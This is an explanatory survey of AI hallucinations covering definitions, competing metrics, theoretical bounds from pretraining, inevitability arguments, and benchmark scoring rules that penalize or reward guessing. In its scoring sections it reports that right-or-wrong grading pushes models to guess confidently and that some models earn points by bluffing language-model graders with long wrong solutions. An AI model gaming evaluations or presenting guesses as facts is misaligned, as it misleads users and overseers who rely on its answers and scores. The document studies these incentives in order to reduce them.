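# Reducing AI hallucinations in model development, deployment and use

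## What a hallucination is, how it is counted and who can act on it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are usually fluent whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the document the model was working from. A reply such as "I don't know" or a request for more information is an abstention, not a hallucination.

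The word "hallucination" comes from research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Summarization researchers borrowed it for claims missing from the original document, and it has since spread to false statements on any subject. The term has stuck, although some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "error" because "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things.

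A laboratory can change how it trains a model, a company can change the product it builds around the model, and the user can change the question or check the answer. It is hard to tell which of these reduces hallucinations most and how much they depend on each other, partly because people count hallucinations differently.

### False about the world, or false to a document

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and said Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007. Kalai finished in 2001, and all three chatbots made false claims about the world by giving the wrong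 title and year.

A claim can also contradict a document the model was given. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarizes notifications showed BBC News readers the line "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest as the suspect in the killing of a health insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC complained of a false headline, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. The summaries came from a small language model running on the phone (Willison, 2024). A reader could have caught this error by checking the BBC's text, but would need a source from outside the conversation to catch the wrong dissertation titles.

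Researchers often call the BBC kind "intrinsic" and the dissertation kind "extrinsic", but the labels vary between papers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines an extrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the model's *training data* and treats factual correctness as a separate matter. Suppose a model's training data stop in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Paris games, it names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics. *HalluLens* counts that answer as a factual failure and not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. But if a user gives a model a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination by the paper's definition, even though the games were in Paris, because it contradicts the document.

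The stale Olympics reply is wrong for a person who relies on it, and most measures in use would count it as an error. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because a web search would fix the stale answer but better recall of old training data would not.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should state three things: what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts its source but is correct. They ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has actually reduced, and whether the gain would carry over to another setting. *HalluWorld* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. It reports tests of a dozen models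 in artificial environments where every fact is known. The leading models made almost no errors about what they had just observed, but still made errors about what they had to remember.

Researchers also disagree about how to count claims that nobody can verify. In the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) count all such claims as hallucinations to keep the standard clear, while Liu and colleagues would mark them "unknown". In long answers, this choice alone could substantially change a published hallucination rate.

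### Who controls each step

The dissertation question passes through eight steps, and at each one somebody can make a wrong answer more or less likely. The steps fall into three layers: development (the laboratory), deployment (whoever builds the product) and use (the person asking).

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text that the laboratory chooses. Kalai's title may occur in that text many times, once or never, and the model learns rare facts less reliably. In post-training, the laboratory shapes behavior with examples, preferences and rewards. It can reward either "I don't know" or a confident title as a reply to the dissertation question. Finally, the laboratory picks which version to release, largely by benchmark scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy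 incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing at the title can raise a version's score but never lower it. They add that scores also guide the choice of data and algorithms well before release. Academics and independent firms write many of the benchmarks, so people outside the laboratory have some influence on these choices.

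Deployment belongs to the company or programmer who builds on the finished model. The builder writes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. OpenAI calls these instructions "developer messages" and reserves the word "system" for its own. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, the builder's instructions take priority over the user's when they conflict, and the user may never see them. The builder also decides whether the model can search, which might let it find a dissertation title in a library catalogue. The builder can also check the output before showing it, for instance by asking the question more than once and withholding the answer if the replies disagree. That would probably have worked for the dissertation title, since one chatbot gave three different titles in answer to the same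 question, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the first Kalai paper.

The user controls the prompt and what to do with the answer. The prompt can request caution, but the model may not comply. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. After getting an answer, the user can look up a cited title, ask for a source, or believe the answer. Only the user controls that choice, but checking takes time and some prior suspicion.

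One organization may hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains the models and also runs ChatGPT, while a hospital that rents a model can alter only the deployment steps. Apple built both the model and the feature that garbled the BBC's headline. The iPhone's owner, who had typed no prompt, could do little except open the notification and read the story. OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec's rules describe the model, not the whole product. The rules make truthfulness a default that developers and users can override only by explicit instruction.

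The steps also depend on one another. Instructing a model in the system prompt to abstain when unsure will do little good if training has left it as confident in an invented title as in a real one.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Most tests of factual knowledge classify each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. Let *c*, *w* and *a* be the number of each, and *n* their total. Suppose two models take the same test of 1,000 questions. Model A gets 500 right and 450 wrong and abstains on 50. Model B gets 400 right and 60 wrong and abstains on 540.

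| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | (*c* + *w*) / *n* | 95% | 46% |
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 50% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 90% | 10% |
| Net score (−100 to 100) | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *n* | 5 | 34 |

A is more accurate, but B has a much lower hallucination rate and a much better net score. A laboratory that chose between them on accuracy alone would release A, which produces more than seven times as many false answers. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in real models on a test called SimpleQA, where its older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

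The formulas for accuracy, hallucination rate and net score follow *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, except that the benchmark has a fourth pile for partly correct answers. A's hallucination rate of 90% means that when A failed to produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. The rate is not the share of A's answers that are false, since just over half of them are true.

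Other researchers use the same name for different fractions. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 45% for A and 6% for B. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions only, which gives 47% and 13%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the denominator in one of its two rates. Two papers could therefore report 45% and 90% for the same model.

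Instructions also affect measured hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues tell every model before each question that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The standard SimpleQA question does not include this advice, so rates from the two tests are not comparable even where the fractions match.

Three categories are also a crude way to sort replies. The *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions, a reply of "I don't know" followed by two possible names, one of them correct, counts as an abstention.

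Calibration measures something else: whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance, and the same holds at every other percentage, the forecaster is well calibrated. For a model the condition is

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. A model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it attaches 0% confidence to every answer, while a model that is always right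 never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error if it also attaches 0% confidence to every answer.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

There are two ways to get fewer false answers from a model: make it right more often, through better training or by supplying documents, or have it abstain where it would have been wrong. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents false content but adds no knowledge. More accurate models do not necessarily hallucinate less. Among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, the larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

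Suppose Model B is Model A with an output check added, so that B gives only answers A would also have given. The check has then withheld 490 answers, of which 390 were wrong and 100 were right. Withholding the 100 right answers is over-abstention, which is the drawback of the check. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, B is far better. The two models are equally good when a wrong answer does about a quarter (100/390) as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm may be less than that for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but it is surely more for someone looking up a drug dose.

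The check helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it had withheld 490 of A's answers at random, it would have removed about 258 right ones and 232 wrong ones, and the net score would have fallen from 5 to about 2. Good calibration does not guarantee this ability. If A attached 53% confidence to every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to withhold.

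Model C is Model A after better training has turned 200 of its wrong answers into right ones, leaving 700 right, 250 wrong and 50 abstentions. C's net score is 45, higher than B's 34. Its hallucination rate is 83%, only slightly lower than A's, and it still produces four times as many false answers as B. C is a better choice than B unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one.

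The hallucination rate can rise even as a model improves. If B learned the answers to 300 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would give the same number of false answers, but its rate would double from 10% to 20% because the denominator would include fewer abstentions. A model that abstained on every question would be useless, yet its hallucination rate would be zero.

Evaluating an intervention therefore requires at least two numbers, the errors it prevented and the correct answers it lost. Developers sometimes make the opposite trade, accepting more errors to get more answers. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. Such totals don't show how many correct answers were lost, because a model that gains 100 and loses 100 others has the same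 accuracy as before. Finding the losses requires comparing answers to the same questions before and after the change.

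## Why pretraining leaves a model with facts it cannot get right

Pretraining adjusts a model until the probabilities it assigns to sentences roughly match how often people write them. Nobody checks at this stage whether the sentences it produces are true. Falsehoods in the training documents are one source of errors, but in their 2026 paper Kalai and colleagues proved that a model pretrained on perfectly accurate text should still produce errors, and they gave a formula for the minimum.

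This cannot be proved for every model, because some never err. As Kalai and colleagues noted in their 2025 preprint, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no mistakes, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. The goal of pretraining is to predict new text, and both models do this badly. The theorem therefore has to apply to models that predict well and exclude these two.

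### From writing statements to judging them

The proof turns a program that writes statements into one that classifies them. Plausible statements of a given kind, such as sentences that give a named person's birthday, are either valid (*V*) or errors (*E*). In a test called Is-It-Valid, half of the items come from real text, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid.

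Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then relates the model's writing to its judging:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- *err* is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
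- *err_iiv* is the share of test items that the model mislabels.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/|*E*| line and the share of real text that does.

The model can mislabel an item in two ways. The first is to label a false statement valid, which it does only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|*E*|. The statement's chance of appearing in the test is 1/(2|*E*|), because errors make up half the test. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's writing errors as to its judging errors.

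The model can also label a true statement invalid by giving it too low a probability. If much of real text falls below the threshold in this way, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its own output there. There are only |*V*| valid statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so they can make up very little of that share and the rest must be errors.

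Suppose, for example, that the training data omit the birthdays of 1,000 people, and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates for each. Of the 365,000 possible statements, 364,000 are false. The model gives every statement a probability just below the line, so it labels everything invalid and mislabels all the true items, which are half the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1,000/364,000 − 0, or 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

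The minimum does not constrain a model that always abstains. All of its output lies above the line, while hardly any real text does, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum drops to zero or below.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the line, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training should find such a simple improvement. A small δ is a weaker requirement than the weather forecaster's calibration, because it concerns one cut-off rather than every level of confidence. Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

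### The singleton rate

Theorem 1 does not identify which facts a model will get wrong, so Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Knowing one person's birthday, for example, does not help a model predict another's. They define the singleton rate (sr) as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

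The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 insects in a trap belong to species that appear only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday entries in a corpus are for people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday entries would be for people whose birthdays the corpus omits. A calibrated model offers dates for such people about as often as real text does, and those dates are nearly always wrong. It should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

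The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability over the draw of the facts and the training data, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples and δ near zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum of about 19%. With only a million examples the minimum is about 8%, so the rule of thumb needs a large corpus.

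The bound would hold even if a model remembered every singleton perfectly, because singletons only indicate how many other facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so no general argument of this kind could give a much higher minimum.

Capitals of countries appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong. Models miscount letters for a different reason. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The rule for counting letters is simple, but models process text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which hide the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

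The singleton rate does not easily explain invented references to books and articles, which have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear online more than once, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data would. The invented dissertation titles may be an example, if Kalai's real title appeared several times in the chatbots' training data.

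### What the result assumes

Kalai and Vempala (2023) first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their model had no prompts and no way to abstain. They estimated that if half of all posts about who ate what, where and when appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its own statements of this kind. The later theorem adds prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid response, but it keeps three main assumptions.

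One assumption behind the result is that the training data contain no errors. This makes the result stronger. Real corpora contain many errors that models copy, so models trained on them should have higher error rates.

The facts must also be arbitrary. If a rule connects them, as in spelling or arithmetic, a model can learn to tell valid statements from errors it has never seen, so err_iiv may be close to zero. The theorem then no longer implies that the model must make mistakes, although a poorly designed model may still make them.

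The last assumption, calibration, matters most for anyone trying to reduce hallucinations. The bound subtracts δ, so a model that is miscalibrated enough can have a low error rate. But miscalibration does not always help. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, returned to the older setting without abstentions and showed that anything that makes statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for a good guess. To avoid hallucinating, it has to repeat what it has read or, if the setting allows it, abstain.

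### Tests with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by building training sets with known singleton rates. They first used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and used it to generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%.

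The slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relation varied considerably with the type of model and the data, and they claim only a qualitative relation. They found the same direction when they fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies.

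The newest test used much larger models and found a benefit in training on rare facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, then tested the models on materials that entered a public database after the training data ended. The models identified more of these new materials as this share rose. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, a higher share led gpt-oss-20b to produce both more correct discoveries and more hallucinations.

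Chemical formulas are less arbitrary than birthdays, so a guess about an unseen material has a reasonable chance of being right. A developer who removed rare examples from a corpus to reduce hallucinations might therefore lose good guesses as well as bad ones. Neither team pretrained a large model from scratch, so the singleton relation remains untested in large-scale pretraining, where it would matter most.

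### What developers can change

Removing falsehoods from the corpus should reduce the errors that a model copies, such as popular misconceptions. It cannot lower the minimum in the theorem, because the theorem already assumes perfect data. Adding more data may not lower it much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because new documents add new one-off facts.

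**Repeating rare facts.** If a developer copies a fact ten times, it is no longer a singleton (a fact that appears only once in the training data), but the copies add no information about birthdays missing from the corpus. The theorem assumes that training examples are drawn independently, and ten copies of one obituary are not independent. Copying can still help as a form of deliberate miscalibration, which makes a model favor facts it has learned well over uncertain ones.

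Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning. In the smaller T5 model, the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that were false) fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%, and repetition at both the start and the end didn't help any of the models. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could expect from a modern chatbot. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

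Laboratories usually remove duplicates. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that too much repetition can harm a model and that careful removal of duplicates often improves its overall performance. There is probably no single right number of repetitions. In experiments on code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text reported in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), larger models did best with more repetitions if the training budget grew in proportion to model size, but with fewer if the amount of training data stayed fixed.

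**Larger models.** Making a model larger helps it retain more of the facts in its corpus, which may include many book and article titles that a smaller model would fail to retain. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the network). Accuracy on rare facts rises slowly with size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found it rose in proportion to the logarithm of size in one family of models, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size by the same factor.

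Storing rare knowledge separately may be more efficient. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) reports that small models with added memory banks for such knowledge matched ordinary models with twice as many parameters. But none of this supplies a birthday that the corpus lacks, and Jackson and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are not reliably better at abstaining when they lack one.

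If examples of "I don't know" are added to the corpus, a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer. Suppose 20% of the birthday entries in a corpus are singletons, and the number of birthday entries is then doubled by adding ones, scattered at random, that give "I don't know" in place of a date. The singleton rate falls to 10%, and so does the minimum error rate. But the model now abstains on half of all questions, including many it could have answered, and at least about 20% of the answers it does give are still wrong. The abstentions would have to fall on the questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Placing them there takes some knowledge of what the particular model has learned, which the people who wrote the text did not have.

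In pretraining, developers can realistically aim to widen what the model knows and retains. Teaching it to abstain on the rest is mostly a task for post-training, where benchmark scoring can discourage abstaining.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that no method could ever eliminate hallucination, which they define as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output for a question. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. They list all models and all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, and a refinement of the argument makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions.

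Xu and colleagues' proof holds for any architecture or training data, but it does little to explain why models get birthdays wrong. It shows that for any list of models, there is a possible set of correct answers that each model gets wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues construct this set from the models' own answers. They also allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination, though they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their most general theorem does not apply to systems that draw on outside knowledge such as databases.

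Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, models that have only been pretrained. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates, because it answers only well-formed sums and the questions in its database, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The example refutes the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but the program is far less useful than a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much a useful model would have to give up to avoid them.

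Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object on other grounds. Infinitely many questions can together have a tiny probability of being asked, just as infinitely many very long sentences make up almost none of what people type. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. If a real model hallucinates often, they conclude that the cause is its data or algorithm rather than a limit set by computability theory. However, enough data may be far more than anyone has, and the singleton argument suggests that this is true for one-off facts.

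Later proofs cover systems that can abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Bastounis and colleagues that a system that reasons consistently and always answers must be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. To avoid these errors, the system must in effect compute when to give up. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much a system that can abstain can still answer. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no program that always responds can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. If such a program is never wrong, it must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted.

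The two sides mostly address different problems. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can answer every possible question correctly, while their critics have shown that a model doesn't have to answer every question. Neither result gives a hallucination rate for an actual chatbot. Someone's birthday is computable, and a model that doesn't know it can abstain. The practical difficulty is getting the model to do so without also abstaining on birthdays it would have got right.

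## Scoring rules that stop rewarding guesses

A lab that trains a model to abstain may see the model's benchmark scores fall, because accuracy, the usual measure, counts an abstention as a failure.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

In an example from Kalai and colleagues' post for OpenAI, a test asks a model for the birthday of someone it has no information about. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so a guess earns an average of about 0.003 points, while "I don't know" earns zero. The advantage is tiny on one question, but over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know."

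In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any question with right-or-wrong grading. They assume that the question has a finite number of plausible answers and that at least one of them earns the point. However unsure the model is, it must then give at least one answer a probability above zero of being correct. Offering that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

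The proof makes no assumption about the model's design. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 preprint that it also covers models that search the web, because guessing still carries no penalty when the search fails. The model doesn't need any information about how the test works, either. If two versions of a model have learned the same facts and one guesses more, that version will score higher on average.

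### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that fed four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine tests made by other researchers. The other two each use a single test. SWE-bench tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert-level knowledge.

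Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and two collections of competition mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore earn a few points, but fewer than a reply with invented facts.

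Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark long wrong solutions as correct, even in mathematics, so a model can earn points by bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues chose the ten tests for their influence, so the review gives little information about less prominent ones. HELM's full collection contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. For example, one question in a test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The review is good evidence about the most prominent tests of 2025 but weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

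### Two models, two rankings

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, without telling them how errors would count.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

These shares come from a separate run and differ somewhat from OpenAI's 2025 figures given earlier, but the pattern is the same. The older o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini leads by 51 points on net score, which deducts a point for each error.

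A much smaller deduction would also reverse the ranking. o4-mini's share of right answers is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its share of wrong answers is 56 percentage points higher, so GPT-5-mini leads whenever the deduction for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points. Someone who prefers o4-mini on these figures must believe a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

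With a one-point penalty per error, both models have net scores below zero, which is what a model would get by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-mini was right on only 43% of the questions it attempted, so it lost more points for wrong answers than it gained for right ones.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

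*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*),

which is the correctness threshold. Going the other way, a tester who wants answers only above a threshold *t* should set the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table applies the rule to a question on which the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
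|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Ordinary accuracy is the first row. Net score is the second, and it still rewards a guess that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

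A tester can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving one point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and earns 0.75 if it abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for an abstention.

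All three versions rank models identically at any one threshold, but they can disagree when a leaderboard averages over several thresholds. If the scoring penalizes errors, the harshest threshold can dominate the average, because each error there subtracts nine points. If it rewards abstentions instead, that threshold has little effect, because a model that always abstains already gets 0.9 out of 1.

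Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. C. K. Chow analyzed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and many school and university exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Candidates in those exams knew about the deduction, but most benchmarks that penalize errors have applied the penalty afterwards, without mentioning it in the question.

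### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues call a test question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it does not. One open-rubric version follows the question with an instruction that the model should abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be right, and a note that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer.

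With a closed rubric, the prompt is the same whatever the penalty. For the 60% question, a benchmark with a penalty of 1 rewards answering, and one with a penalty of 3 rewards abstaining. No single response can be best on both, so a developer has to choose which benchmark to do well on. On benchmarks that don't penalize errors, a cautious model will always score lower than one that guesses. If each question includes its penalty, the same model can answer in one case and abstain in the other, so in principle it can get the best score at every threshold.

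When Kalai and colleagues added a line telling the two OpenAI models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been the less accurate of the two before this change, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often, not from knowing more. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Roughly nine in ten of the guesses it had been withholding were therefore wrong, which suggests that it had missed few correct answers by abstaining.

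Stating the penalty also makes it easier for laboratories to accept a common test. They are unlikely to agree on how bad an error is in general, and a developer could fairly complain about a hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading stays objective when the question states the threshold, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary or random. A tester can also check whether a model's accuracy and errors change as they should from one threshold to the next, without requiring the model to report a probability. Kalai and colleagues call this property "behavioral calibration".

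Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that laboratories already compete on. In SWE-bench, for example, a model could then score higher by admitting that it cannot repair a piece of software than by submitting a faulty repair. Specialized hallucination tests have existed for years, but Kalai and colleagues think these tests have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

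### How a score could change a model

Benchmark scores can affect later outputs only if developers act on them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the OpenAI post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

Suppose a team adds training examples that teach a model to abstain, and its SimpleQA results change from o4-mini's to GPT-5-mini's. Wrong answers fall by 56 points and accuracy falls by 4.6. The team would discard the examples if it tracked only accuracy, but keep them if it tracked net score. The scoring rule can also change whether a method appears to help. In an experiment on four frontier models that a later section describes, a consistency check lowered accuracy under a closed rubric but improved scores under an open one. Similarly, a team that releases the checkpoint (a version saved during training) with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses, so users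 get more wrong answers.

Developers can also use the grading rule as a training reward, which affects the model much more directly. A later section covers this.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) claim that scores guide development decisions, but they do not test this. They do show that laboratories pay attention to the benchmarks in their review. For instance, Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. But publishing a score is weaker evidence for the claim than choosing a model because of its score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though one of its older models had higher accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that test evidently did not decide the release. A new scoring rule would probably change some development decisions and leave many others unchanged.

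### Varying harm and hedged answers

One objection to any fixed penalty is that the harm from an error depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of an invented meaning for an acronym, which may do little damage, and a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, which could kill someone. An open rubric avoids the problem by giving the model the penalty for an error. It therefore tests whether the model can act on a stated penalty, but not whether it can work out how harmful an error would be. Someone who asks about an elevator will not mention a penalty, so the model has to infer the danger. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed-rubric questions with penalties suited to each context could measure this ability, but say that assessing the harms would be difficult.

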